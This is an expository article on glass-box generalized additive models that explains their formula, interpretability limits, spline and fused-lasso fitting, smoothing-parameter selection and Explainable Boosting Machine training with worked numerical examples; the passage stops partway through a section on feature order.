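# Glass-box additive models: how intelligibility is traded against accuracy and training cost

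## What an additive model is and why people can read it

A generalized additive model, or GAM, is a statistical model that predicts by adding up contributions, one from each feature. A feature is any recorded fact about a case, such as a patient's age or the amount of water in a batch of concrete. Each feature has its own curve, which gives its contribution at each value and can take whatever shape fits the data. The only other term in the prediction is a constant, so a person can see the whole model by looking at the curves and that constant. Machine-learning researchers call such a model a glass box. They call random forests (averages over many decision trees) and neural networks black boxes, because these models usually combine features in too many ways for anyone to follow.

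Single-feature curves cannot express effects that two features have only in combination, so a model restricted to them may be less accurate. Fitting accurate curves can also take a lot of computation. Much of the research on these models aims to measure any loss of accuracy and the computation required, and to find out whether readers are right to trust the curves.

Hastie and Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models in *Generalized Additive Models* (1986). They started from generalized linear models, a family dating from 1972 that includes logistic regression, and replaced the product of each feature and its fixed weight with a smooth function of that feature. The plain additive model, which predicts a number directly, is slightly older. *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) credits it to Friedman and Stuetzle in 1981.

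### The formula

In symbols, the model is

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj)

Here y is the quantity to predict, and E[y] is its expected value, the average of y over cases that share the same feature values. If y is 1 for patients who die and 0 for those who survive, E[y] is the probability of death. The value of feature j is xj, and fj is that feature's shape function, the curve that turns the value into a contribution. The sign Σ denotes the sum of these contributions over all features. The intercept β0 is the same for every case.

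That leaves g, the link function. A sum of curves can come out as any number at all, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, and the link connects the two scales. For predicting an ordinary number, such as a price, no conversion is necessary; g is then the identity link, g(m) = m, and the sum is the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is the logit, g(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which statisticians also call the log-odds. To get from a total s back to a probability, one applies the inverse, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A total of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a total of −1 to about 0.27 and a total of −2 to about 0.12. (Papers are loose about the names. Some call the link "logistic", though strictly the logistic function is the inverse of the link.)

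The formula alone does not determine the height of each curve. Adding 5 to the whole age curve and subtracting 5 from the whole blood-pressure curve changes both graphs but leaves every prediction the same. Hastie and Tibshirani therefore required each function to average zero, E[fj(xj)] = 0, and later authors have kept the rule. In practice, the software subtracts each curve's mean over the training data (the cases used to fit the model) and adds that mean to the intercept. A positive contribution then raises the prediction relative to the average case, and a negative one lowers it.

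*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues on predicting hospital outcomes, gives a second reason for centring: an expert can delete a graph without biasing the remaining predictions, and if all the graphs are deleted, the intercept alone gives the overall rate in the training data. This is exact with the identity link but only approximately true with log-odds, because the conversion to probability is not linear and the average probability can shift a little even when the average total does not.

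### One prediction worked by hand

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of an illness from age and blood pressure. Its intercept is −1.2. The age curve is +0.8 at the patient's age, and the blood-pressure curve is +0.3 at the patient's blood pressure.

| Step | Contribution | Running total (log-odds) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.231 |
| Age | +0.8 | −0.4 | 0.401 |
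| Blood pressure | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.475 |

The predicted probability is about 0.475. The same column of numbers explains the prediction. Age contributed +0.8, blood pressure contributed +0.3, and there is no remainder. A reader can also see immediately how a different input would change the prediction. For a younger patient with the same blood pressure, whose age contribution is −0.2, the total is −1.1 and the probability is 0.25.

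*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source package from Microsoft whose main glass-box model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, is a GAM with curves built from small decision trees. Each curve is stored as a lookup table, and the model makes a prediction by looking up one value per feature and adding these values to an intercept. A toy example in the package's documentation, *EBM Internals*, has three rows of data, each with a country and a number. For the row with Fiji and 8.0, the model adds 84.55 for the country and 15.45 for the number to an intercept of 450, giving a prediction of 550. Those two contributions are the heights of the published graphs at those points, and the package prints the same figures when a user requests an explanation of the prediction.

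The exactness holds on the scale of the sum but not on the probability scale. In the table, blood pressure's +0.3 raises the probability by 7.4 percentage points when added after age, but would raise it by only 5.8 points, from 0.231 to 0.289, if added straight to the intercept. On the odds scale, p / (1 − p), +0.3 multiplies the odds by about 1.35 for every patient.

### Between the straight line and the unrestricted model

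If every fj is a straight line, fj(xj) = βj·xj, the additive model becomes linear or logistic regression, with one slope per feature. At the other extreme, an unrestricted model, y = f(x1, ..., xn), can combine any number of features in any way. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, rate the three kinds of model with plus signs. Linear models get three for intelligibility and one for accuracy, unrestricted models get the reverse, and additive models get two for each. The ranking is a rule of thumb, as Lou and colleagues describe additive models as more accurate than linear ones "on many data sets".

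One of their examples is predicting the compressive strength of concrete from eight numerical features, using 1,030 samples. The fitted curve for cement is close to a straight line, but those for water and for the age of the concrete bend sharply. Linear regression had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 10.43, and an additive model with smooth curves had 5.67. RMSE, the usual error measure when the target is a number, is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses weigh heavily. The example also casts some doubt on the three plus signs for the intelligibility of linear models, because a slope is easy to read but misleading where the true relation bends.

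What additive models cannot represent is an interaction, an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, illustrate this with the function

y = log(x1²·x3) + x2·x3

For positive values, log(x1²·x3) = 2·log(x1) + log(x3), because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. This part can therefore be split into one curve for x1 and one for x3. The part x2·x3 cannot be split this way. Raising x2 by one adds 1 to y when x3 is 1 and 5 when x3 is 5, so a single curve for x2 cannot show its effect in both cases.

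An additive model still captures part of the product. Say x2 and x3 vary independently, with averages 2 and 3. Then

x2·x3 = 3·x2 + 2·x3 − 6 + (x2 − 2)·(x3 − 3)

and everything before the last term is additive. At x2 = 4 and x3 = 5 the true product is 20, the additive part gives 16, and the missing 4 is the interaction. A model with added functions of two features could recover it. Whether something counts as an interaction also depends on the link: if g is the logarithm, a plain product of two positive features becomes a sum and an additive model fits it perfectly.

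### What "intelligible" covers

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke define their aim as ensuring that "users can understand the contribution of individual features in the model". This definition allows curves of any shape but rules out complex interactions. It is useful because one can check whether a model meets it by looking at the formula. Because it covers only what the formula shows, it leaves out several things a person might expect from a model described as understandable.

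The graphs of an additive model don't show causes. Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with added terms for some pairs of features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, with a predicted probability of about 0.93, the six largest contributions all came from doses of drugs, among them prednisone, which suppresses the immune system, and etoposide, an anticancer drug. This doesn't show that withholding the drugs would have kept the patient out of hospital. More likely, the patient had a cancer that was responding badly to aggressive treatment, but that explanation comes from medical knowledge. The graphs contain only the association between high doses and readmission, and Caruana and colleagues state that the model is not causal.

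The same model had 4,456 terms, which is far more graphs than anyone will study. Lou and colleagues had conceded in 2012 that even linear models stop being intelligible once they have hundreds of terms. The remedy in the hospital study was to sort each patient's contributions separately, since usually fewer than a hundred of them mattered. This keeps single predictions readable but does not help someone who wants to check the whole model for errors before it is used.

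Even a single weight can be hard to read correctly. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues give the example of a weight of 1.61 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 5. It raises a risk of 0.10 to about 0.36 and a risk of 0.25 to about 0.63, which few people could work out in their heads. They tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan on logistic regressions with just two features. Participants saw the weights, an input and the resulting output, and had to say how the output would change if one feature changed. Most got the direction right. When asked for the size of the change, they most often answered "don't know", and wrong answers outnumbered right ones. When a straight ramp replaced the S-shaped logistic function in each model, so that a weight meant a fixed change in probability, most answers were correct. The 95% confidence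 interval for the gain in the success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points.

The test was hard because nobody told the participants what kind of model they were looking at. It also used linear weights, whereas a GAM has curves, and graphs of those curves might make the model easier or harder to understand. Both kinds of model use the log-odds scale, so it would be wise to print the probabilities next to any such graphs shown to doctors or loan officers.

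People who can see the contributions may still use them poorly. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, 2024) compared decisions that people made with a black-box model and with an interpretable one, and found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them too much. The degree of overreliance differed between models that one would consider equally interpretable.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

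The main alternative to a readable model is to train a black box and explain its predictions with a separate method. LIME fits a small, simple model to the black box's outputs in the neighbourhood of one case. SHAP divides the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for one case among the features, using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that if a model has no interactions, the standard version of SHAP recovers its curves exactly, even when the features are correlated. If there are interactions, SHAP adds them to the scores of the single features. In the product example above, the interaction of 4 at x2 = 4 and x3 = 5 is split equally between the two features, so x2 receives 6 + 2 = 8. If x3 changes to 1, the interaction becomes −4 and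 x2 receives 6 − 2 = 4, although x2 has not changed. Plotting x2's scores against x2 therefore gives a scatter of points, where a GAM would have a line. The scores still add up to the right total, but a list of them no longer determines the model, whereas the numbers that explain a GAM are the model itself.

### Errors and how to measure them

The usual score for yes-or-no outcomes is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who died, than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are too high.

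A residual is the difference between an observed value and the fitted one. Small residuals on the training data do not prove that a model is good. The three-row example from InterpretML reproduces its data almost perfectly, yet the documentation describes it as extremely overfit. An overfit model has fitted the chance features of its sample along with the real pattern, so it does worse on new cases. Researchers therefore measure error on data they kept out of training.

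Hastie and Tibshirani illustrate the trade-off between bias and variance with a curve drawn by fitting a short line to the points inside a moving window. If the window holds a single point, the curve runs through every observation and would look very different if drawn from another sample of the same population. This sensitivity to the sample is called variance. If the window always includes all the data, the result is one straight line, which changes little from sample to sample but is wrong wherever the true relation bends, a systematic error called bias. A wider window smooths the curve more, and a good width lies between these extremes.

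Bagging is another way to reduce variance. It trains the model on many random resamples of the data and averages the results, so that the quirks of any one sample tend to cancel out. The spread of the results also gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Caruana and colleagues trained a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia on 100 resamples and used the spread to draw error bars around each curve. The bars on the age curve were wide for patients over 90, and they attributed an apparent drop in risk after age 100 to probable overfitting, since the data included very few people that old.

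## Fitting the curves with splines

A spline is a smooth curve built from simple polynomial pieces, joined at points called knots. Most statistical software for additive models uses splines as shape functions. *Method* (2025), a guide to additive models for animal scientists, still presents splines with a penalty on wiggliness as the way to learn a curve from data. Splines are convenient because they turn the search for an unknown curve into an ordinary regression. Like the width of a moving window, the penalty trades bias against variance, and the software can set the penalty's strength from the data.

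### From a curve to a regression

For a single feature x, the software takes K fixed functions b1(x), ..., bK(x), called basis functions, and writes the curve as a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = β1·b1(x) + β2·b2(x) + ... + βK·bK(x)

A common choice is the B-spline basis, in which each function is a smooth bump that covers a few neighbouring intervals between knots. The pieces are usually cubic polynomials that agree in height, slope and curvature where they meet, so the curve has no visible joins. Only the weights β are unknown, and raising one lifts the curve only under its bump.

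The values of the K basis functions at the n data points form a table with n rows and K columns, and the curve's values at those points are a weighted sum of the columns. For an additive model, the software puts the tables of all the features side by side in one matrix, X = [1 : X1 : X2 : ... : Xp], where the column of ones carries the intercept. Subtracting the mean from each column of a feature's table and dropping one of the columns, as Simon Wood's lecture slides describe, makes that feature's curve average zero. With ten basis functions for each of the eight features in the concrete data, X then has 1,030 rows and 1 + 8 × 9 = 73 columns, so the model has 73 coefficients.

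### The roughness penalty

Plain least squares on such a table has an awkward dependence on K. Too few basis functions and the curve cannot bend where it should; too many and it chases noise. The usual solution is to be generous with K and charge the curves for bending. The fit then minimizes

‖y − Xβ‖² + Σ λj ∫ fj''(x)² dx

The first term is the sum of squared errors. In the second, fj'' is the second derivative of curve j, the rate at which its slope changes, and the integral adds up its square along the feature's range. A straight line has a second derivative of zero, so it adds no penalty. The smoothing parameter λj weights the penalty. A very large λj forces the curve into a straight line, and a very small one lets it follow the data closely.

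The integral is less trouble than it looks. Because f'' is itself a weighted sum of the functions bk'', the penalty equals βᵀSβ, where S is a fixed table of the integrals ∫ bi''(x)·bk''(x) dx. Everything is then quadratic in the weights, and the answer has a closed form:

β̂ = (XᵀX + Σ λjSj)⁻¹ Xᵀy

With every λj at zero this is the ordinary least-squares formula.

The penalty also explains why splines are the right choice. For one feature, the smooth function that minimizes the penalized error is always a cubic spline with a knot at every distinct data point. Far fewer knots are enough, though. Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, points out that the error from using only K evenly spaced knots shrinks like 1/K⁴, while the error due to noise cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of data points. Theory suggests letting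 K grow only in proportion to n^(1/5), so a hundred times more data needs about 2.5 times as many basis functions.

### Three points by hand

P-splines, which Eilers and Marx proposed in 1996, replace the integral with the squared second differences of neighbouring weights, (βk+1 − 2βk + βk−1)². This makes a small example possible. Take three evenly spaced points with outcomes (0, 3, 0) and give each its own weight, so that the weights are the fitted values. The quantity to minimize is

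β1² + (β2 − 3)² + β3² + λ(β1 − 2β2 + β3)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives β1 = β3 = s and β2 = 3 − 2s, where s = 6λ/(1 + 6λ).

| λ | Fitted values | Sum of squared errors | Squared second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 36 |
| 0.1 | (0.38, 2.25, 0.38) | 0.84 | 14.06 |
| 1 | (0.86, 1.29, 0.86) | 4.41 | 0.73 |
| 10 | (0.98, 1.03, 0.98) | 5.80 | 0.01 |
| very large | (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 0 |

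At λ = 1 the two terms add up to 5.14, compared with 36 for reproducing the data exactly and 6 for a flat line. The fitted values sum to 3 in every row, so the average stays the same while the spike shrinks as λ grows. The fit approaches the best straight line, which is flat here because the data are symmetric. Outcomes of (0, 3, 6) already lie on a straight line, so they would be unchanged at any λ. The calculation is the same whether the 3 was a measurement error or a real effect, so at λ = 1 a real spike of height 3 appears on the graph as a bump of 0.43.

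### Choosing λ

The training error is no guide to λ, because it is always lowest at λ = 0. One could leave out each observation in turn, predict it from the others and pick the λ with the smallest error. Generalized cross-validation (GCV), which dates from 1979, approximates this from a single fit per λ:

GCV(λ) = n·‖y − ŷ‖² / (n − τ)²

Here ŷ are the fitted values and τ is the effective degrees of freedom, the trace (sum of the diagonal entries) of (XᵀX + Σ λjSj)⁻¹XᵀX. It counts the weights, adjusted for how much the penalty has shrunk them. For a single curve with K basis functions, τ is K when λ is zero and falls towards 2 as λ grows, because the curve approaches a straight line, which has only a height and a slope. A more flexible curve lowers both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio falls only if the numerator shrinks by a larger proportion.

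A set of online course notes fits an additive model to the wages of 3,000 American men, using age, calendar year and education. GCV gave the age curve 4.9 effective degrees of freedom and the year curve 1.1, which makes the year curve almost a straight line. The intercept and education levels add five more, so the total, τ, is about 11. The average squared error was about 1,231, and multiplying it by (3,000/2,989)² gives the reported GCV score of 1,240. At this sample size, one more degree of freedom lowers the GCV score if it cuts the squared error by more than about 0.07%.

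However, GCV needs more than three points to choose λ. In the example above, the sum of squared errors is 6s² and n − τ equals s, so the score is 3 × 6 = 18 for every positive λ. Three points contain only one bend, and there is no way to tell from them whether it is real.

The main alternative to GCV is marginal likelihood, usually called REML. It treats the penalty as a prior belief that smooth curves are more probable than wiggly ones, and chooses the λ under which curves drawn at random from that prior would best account for the data. Wood applies it to global mean temperature since 1850, using 50 basis functions, and gets a curve with 11.7 effective degrees of freedom.

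### Yes-or-no outcomes

With a logit link, least squares cannot work directly on the outcomes, because the log-odds of a 0 or a 1 are infinite. The software instead looks for the curves that make the observed outcomes most probable, less the roughness penalty. No closed formula exists for these, but penalized iteratively reweighted least squares (P-IRLS) reaches them through a series of ordinary penalized regressions. Each round has four steps:

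1. Compute every case's current total η and its probability p.
2. Replace the outcome y with a pseudo-outcome z = η + (y − p)/(p(1 − p)).
3. Give the case the weight w = p(1 − p).
4. Fit the curves to z by penalized least squares, with each squared error multiplied by w.

The rounds continue until the curves stop changing. For patients whose current predicted probability of death is 0.2, η is −1.39. A patient who died gets z = 3.61 and one who survived gets z = −2.64, both with weight 0.16. If one in five of these patients died, the average of z is −1.39, the same as η, so these patients don't shift the curves. If more of them died, the average is higher and the curves move up.

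The GCV formula still works for choosing λ, with the squared error replaced by the deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a perfect fit and the model. Wood's slides describe two ways to search for λ. Choosing a new λ in every round of P-IRLS uses little memory but may never converge. Running P-IRLS to the end for each trial λ does converge and is usually better.

### Backfitting and local scoring

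When Hastie and Tibshirani introduced these models, they fitted them without the large matrix. Their backfitting algorithm needs only a smoother, meaning any routine that draws a curve through a scatterplot. It starts with all curves at zero and fits the first one to the outcomes. It then fits the second curve to whatever the first leaves unexplained, and so on through the features. Next, it returns to the first curve and refits it to what all the others leave unexplained, and it keeps cycling until the curves stop changing.

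An example with two yes-or-no features shows why one pass is not enough. Suppose the outcome is exactly 4·x1 + 2·x2, and the data contain two rows with neither feature, two with both, one with only x1 and one with only x2. The overall average is 3, and the correct centred contributions are ±2 for x1 and ±1 for x2. For yes-or-no features, the smoother takes averages. The first pass gives x1 ±2.33, which is too large because x1 tends to occur with x2 and picks up part of its effect. That leaves only ±0.89 for x2. The second pass gives ±2.04 and ±0.99, and each further pass cuts the remaining error by a factor of nine.

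With splines and fixed values of λ, each refit finds the best curve for one feature given the others, so it can never increase the penalized squared error. The cycle therefore converges to the same answer as the closed formula. The lecture notes *Additive Models, Trees, and Related Methods* derive this equivalence and state that backfitting converges for linear smoothers in general, whose fitted values are fixed weighted sums of the outcomes. However, backfitting does not choose λ, and Wood gives this as the reason statisticians developed methods that estimate the smoothness along with the curves.

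For yes-or-no outcomes, Hastie and Tibshirani put backfitting inside an outer loop and called the method local scoring. The outer loop computes the same pseudo-outcomes and weights as P-IRLS, and the inner loop uses the weights to backfit the curves to the pseudo-outcomes.

In their 2012 comparison, Lou and colleagues used decision trees as the smoother. On numerical outcomes this worked about as well as boosting, which adds small corrections to the curves and never discards them. On classification tasks, some runs diverged or failed to stop, and the error jumped whenever local scoring recomputed the pseudo-outcomes. Larger trees made these problems worse. On a dataset of spam emails, the error rate of backfitted boosted trees rose from 5.4% with two leaves per tree to 13.1% with sixteen. Backfitted splines and P-IRLS both had an error rate of 6.4% on the same data, so backfitting alone did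 not cause the high error.

Lou and colleagues attributed the trouble to difficulty in finding good pseudo-outcomes, and suspected that backfitting with large trees gets stuck in poor solutions. The formula for z suggests how this could happen. If a case has p = 0.01 and the outcome turns out to be 1, its pseudo-outcome lies 100 units above its current total. The weight of 0.0099 is meant to limit the case's influence, and in a spline it does, since the curve also has to fit the neighbouring cases. A tree that puts the case in a leaf of its own will fit the 100 in full, because the weighted average of a single value is that value, whatever the weight. Trees also use the outcomes to choose their split points, so they are not linear smoothers and the usual convergence results do not cover them.

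### What mgcv and pyGAM do

The standard spline software is mgcv, Wood's package for the statistical language R. According to R Documentation's *smooth.terms*, its default curves are thin plate regression splines, which have no knots in the usual sense. The package starts with one basis function per data point, rearranges these functions into combinations ordered from smooth to wiggly, and keeps only the smoothest. Users must still choose the number to keep, k, and R Documentation's *Basis dimension choice for smooths* calls the defaults "essentially arbitrary". With k = 10, a curve can use at most 9 effective degrees of freedom, and the penalty normally brings it below that. A curve close to this limit probably needs a larger k.

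The package also offers P-splines, although R Documentation's *P-splines in GAMs* notes that penalties on derivatives tend to give slightly lower error. The difference is seldom visible. *Smoothing*, a set of slides, compares the options on measurements of acceleration over time, and P-splines, cubic splines and thin plate splines all produce nearly the same curve. Only an adaptive smoother, whose penalty varies along the feature, can look very different. The strength of the penalty and whether it can vary evidently matter more than the choice of basis.

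The usual Python package is pyGAM. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tried several spline methods from both packages and chose pyGAM's cubic splines, with GCV and at most 50 knots. More knots were unworkable on their larger datasets and did not improve the results on the smaller ones.

Spline software can also draw confidence bands without refitting the model. For a numerical outcome with noise variance σ², the uncertainty in the weights, and so the width of the band at any x, follows from a matrix the fit already uses, (XᵀX + Σ λjSj)⁻¹σ². For yes-or-no outcomes, the same formula with the P-IRLS weights included holds approximately in large samples. A 95% band contains the true curve about 95% of the time on average over the observed range, but Wood warns that coverage can be higher or lower at any particular value, so the band should not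 be used to test a single dip or peak.

Small datasets with yes-or-no outcomes need particular care. *Additive Models, Trees, and Related Methods* simulates outcomes from two known curves and fits the curves from 250 observations and then from 50. The fit from 50 observations is very poor, because whole regions contain only 1s or only 0s and the estimated log-odds there tend towards infinity. A huge increase in the standard errors is the warning sign.

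### Sharp thresholds

Spline fitting assumes that the true curve is smooth. When it is, the penalty lets the estimate at each point draw on nearby data, which helps most when data are scarce. But many real relations have sharp steps. Lou and colleagues mention freezing and boiling points, as well as loans, school admissions and medical treatments that depend on a cut-off.

Take six evenly spaced points with outcomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and apply the penalty from the three-point example with λ = 1. The fitted values are

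(−0.10, 0.06, 0.31, 0.69, 0.94, 1.10)

The step has become a ramp, so a reader of the graph would conclude that the effect sets in gradually. The curve also overshoots at both ends, going below 0 and above 1 where the data are flat. A smaller λ would help at the step, but the same λ applies along the whole curve, so the curve would then follow the noise in the flat stretches. Chang and colleagues found this kind of problem in hospital data, where a spline missed a sudden drop in risk and was distorted around it.

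### FLAM: a penalty on jumps

Petersen, Witten and Simon (2014), in *Fused Lasso Additive Model*, replace smoothness with a different assumption, that each curve is flat except at a few jumps. Their method, FLAM, gives every observed value of a feature its own height θ, sorts the values, and penalizes the absolute differences between neighbouring heights. For one feature the quantity to minimize is

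½ Σ (yi − θi)² + λ Σ |θi − θi+1|

The absolute values make the steps exactly flat. A squared penalty would leave small differences between neighbouring heights, because it falls more and more slowly as a difference shrinks. An absolute penalty falls at a constant rate all the way to zero, so neighbouring heights merge unless keeping them apart improves the fit enough. The knots are the places where the heights still differ, so the data determine both their number and their positions.

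On the six-point step with λ = 0.3, the result is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The jump is a little too small, but it is sharp and in the right place. FLAM preserves an isolated spike less well, turning (0, 3, 0) into (0.5, 2, 0.5) at λ = 0.5 and into a flat line at λ = 1, because the penalty counts both of the spike's jumps and only one observation supports them.

With several features, FLAM adds a second penalty on the overall size of each curve, and a setting α between 0 and 1 divides λ between the two penalties. After fitting a feature's steps, the algorithm multiplies them all by 1 − (1 − α)λ/‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the root of their summed squares, or by zero if that number is negative. A feature with a weak effect therefore drops out of the model. The algorithm fits the features in turn, as backfitting does. It is certain to converge to the best solution because the problem is convex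 (it has no false minima) and each penalty involves only one feature. Petersen and colleagues also show that, with the size penalty off, the model's effective degrees of freedom (a measure of its flexibility) are normally one more than the total number of jumps, which readers can count on the graphs.

### CoGA²M: several resolutions at once

A single spline has one set of knots, which may be too coarse in one place and too fine in another. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) fit several splines to each feature and add them up. Their model, CoGA²M, uses 4, 16 and 64 knots. At each resolution it has a linear spline, which joins the heights at the knots with straight lines, and a cubic spline, which also matches a slope at each knot, computed from the heights of neighbouring knots. A straight-line term brings the total to seven components per feature. Their weighted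 sum is still a single curve that one can plot. The model also includes products of these splines for every pair of features. It ranked in the top third of methods on a large benchmark of tabular data.

CoGA²M learns the knot heights and the weights by backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, rather than by solving a regression in closed form. The software computes how the error would change with each parameter, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Training stops when the error on held-out data has not fallen for 100 passes.

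This changes how the model controls roughness. The paper's formulas include the second-difference penalty of P-splines, but Dimitriadis and colleagues set its multiplier to zero, leaving only a penalty on the absolute size of the heights and weights. They also learn this penalty's strength by backpropagation instead of GCV. This is a doubtful substitute because the training loss, as they write it, rises with the strength of the penalty, so gradient steps can only push the strength down, whereas GCV explicitly penalizes every degree of freedom. Much of the protection against overfitting must then come from stopping early and, for numerical outcomes, from a final ridge regression (one that shrinks its weights), whose strength they choose by cross-validation.

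### Curves where data are thin

A curve has a height at every value of its feature, even where there are few or no observations. The standard penalty is zero for a straight line, so beyond the last data point a spline continues straight at its final slope. The six-point fit above ends with a rise of 0.15 per step. Ten steps further on, it would reach 2.6, although no observation was above 1.

The same thing happens inside the observed range wherever a few extreme cases lie far from the rest. In the spam data, Lou and colleagues' spline curves for the frequency of "remove", "hp", the exclamation mark and the dollar sign all slope strongly up or down at the right-hand end, where there are hardly any emails. In a dataset on reoffending, Chang and colleagues found that a spline curve showed risk climbing steeply with the length of a defendant's stay, while FLAM, with similar accuracy, showed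 no effect. They conclude that splines extrapolate over-confidently where samples are small.

The confidence bands give some warning, and in the spam plots they were very wide over the steep stretches. But they depend on the smoothness assumption, and a reader who looks only at the line will miss them. It is safer to also plot the number of observations under each curve, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do.

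Beyond the range of the training data, CoGA²M's spline components stay at their last height, and only the straight-line term continues. In gaps within the range, its curves can still show detail that the data don't support. The curve for superplasticizer, an additive in the concrete data, bends sharply where there are no samples. Even so, when Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions from the training data of 22 datasets and tested on those regions, CoGA²M lost less accuracy on average than LightGBM, a popular package for boosted trees.

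## Fitting the curves with boosted trees

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds its curves from decision trees. A decision tree on one feature cuts the feature's range at one or more thresholds and predicts a constant in each piece, or leaf, so it can jump at a threshold where a spline would change gradually. A single small tree is too crude to serve as a shape function, and a large one fits the noise in the data. Gradient boosting avoids both problems by adding up many small trees, each of which corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. Lou and colleagues adapted it to additive models in 2012. They let each tree use only one feature, which rules out interactions, and cycled through the features in a fixed order, a method called cyclic boosting.

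### The algorithm

The steps below follow the pseudo-code in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) but add an intercept and a stopping rule.

```
sort the values of each feature into bins
intercept = average of y over the training cases
for every feature j and every bin b:  f_j(b) = 0
repeat
    for each feature j in turn
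        for every training case i:
            r_i = y_i - intercept - sum of the case's current contributions
        fit a tree with 2 or 3 leaves that predicts r from feature j alone
        for every bin b of feature j:
            f_j(b) = f_j(b) + ν × (the tree's prediction for bin b)
    measure the error on the validation cases
until the validation error stops falling
```

The learning rate ν is a small number, such as 0.01, that scales down each tree before it is added to the curve. The validation cases are data not used to fit the trees. A pass is one trip through all the features, also called an epoch or a round.

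Binning comes first because it saves time. The slowest part of growing a tree is the search for the best cut, and with bins the software has to consider only the borders between them. Each bin holds roughly the same number of cases. To judge a cut, the software needs only the sum of the residuals on each side, S_L and S_R, and the number of cases on each side, n_L and n_R. The cut reduces the squared error by

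gain = S_L²/n_L + S_R²/n_R − (S_L + S_R)²/(n_L + n_R)

and the tree uses the cut with the largest gain. Each leaf then predicts the average residual of its cases. Missing values get a bin of their own, and InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* adds that categories with fewer than ten cases share one.

The last line of the inner loop turns thousands of trees into a graph. A tree on one feature makes the same prediction for every case in a bin, so the software can add the tree to the curve by adding one number to each entry of a table, then discard the tree. However long the fitting takes, the result for each feature is a lookup table with one height per bin, and its graph is a staircase.

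### Two passes by hand

A small example has four cases with two yes-or-no features, x1 = (0, 0, 1, 1) and x2 = (0, 1, 0, 1), and outcomes y = (0, 2, 4, 6). The exact additive fit starts from the average outcome, 3, then adds −2 when x1 is 0 or +2 when x1 is 1, and −1 when x2 is 0 or +1 when x2 is 1. The learning rate here is 0.5, far higher than in practice.

| Step | Leaf averages | Curve after the step | Residuals after the step |
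|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | both 0 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| Pass 1, x1 | ±2 | x1: ±1 | −2, 0, 0, 2 |
| Pass 1, x2 | ±1 | x2: ±0.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Pass 2, x1 | ±1 | x1: ±1.5 | −1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Pass 2, x2 | ±0.5 | x2: ±0.75 | −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 |

In the first step, the cases with x1 = 0 have residuals −3 and −1, which average −2. Half of that, −1, goes into the curve for x1. After two passes, the prediction for the last case is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25, and the true value is 6. Each pass halves the curves' remaining distance to ±2 and ±1.

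Each pass multiplies the remaining distance in this example by 1 − ν, so at a learning rate of ν = 0.04 the curves need 113 passes to get within 1% of the answer. On real data, training should stop before the curves fit the training data exactly, because the last part of the training error is mostly noise.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome the curves add up to log-odds, and the residual in the pseudo-code no longer makes sense. Lou and colleagues replace it with a pseudo-residual, which tells the tree in which direction, and how urgently, each case's total should move. Their formulas code the outcome as 1 or −1. With outcomes of 1 and 0 and totals in log-odds, the pseudo-residual is simply y − p, where p is the case's current probability, and the height of a leaf is

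Σ(y − p) / Σp(1 − p)

with both sums over the cases in the leaf. The denominator converts a difference in probability into a difference in log-odds.

Suppose a leaf contains 40 patients whose current predicted probability of death is 0.2, and 12 of them died. The model predicted 8 deaths, so the numerator is 4. The denominator is 40 × 0.16 = 6.4, and the leaf height is 0.625. Adding the full height to the patients' log-odds would raise their predicted probability to 0.32, slightly above the observed rate of 0.30. At a learning rate of 0.015, the tree raises their log-odds by only 0.009, and the software then recomputes every probability before it fits the next tree.

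Small steps also reduce the instability that trees caused in backfitting, where a positive case with p = 0.01, alone in a leaf, could move the leaf's height by 100 units. The leaf formula gives the same 100, but InterpretML requires at least four cases per leaf. If the other three are negative cases with the same p, the height falls to 24, and the learning rate then reduces the change to 0.36. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, a copy of the package's release notes, the software switched in February 2024 to LogitBoost, a variant in which the weights p(1 − p) also affect where a tree makes its cut.

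### Why a low learning rate makes feature order harmless

In the four-case example the two features are uncorrelated, so visiting x2 first would give the same curves. When features are correlated, the model can credit the first one visited with effects that either could explain. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes a learning rate so low "that feature order does not matter", and the extreme case of two identical features shows why this is nearly true.

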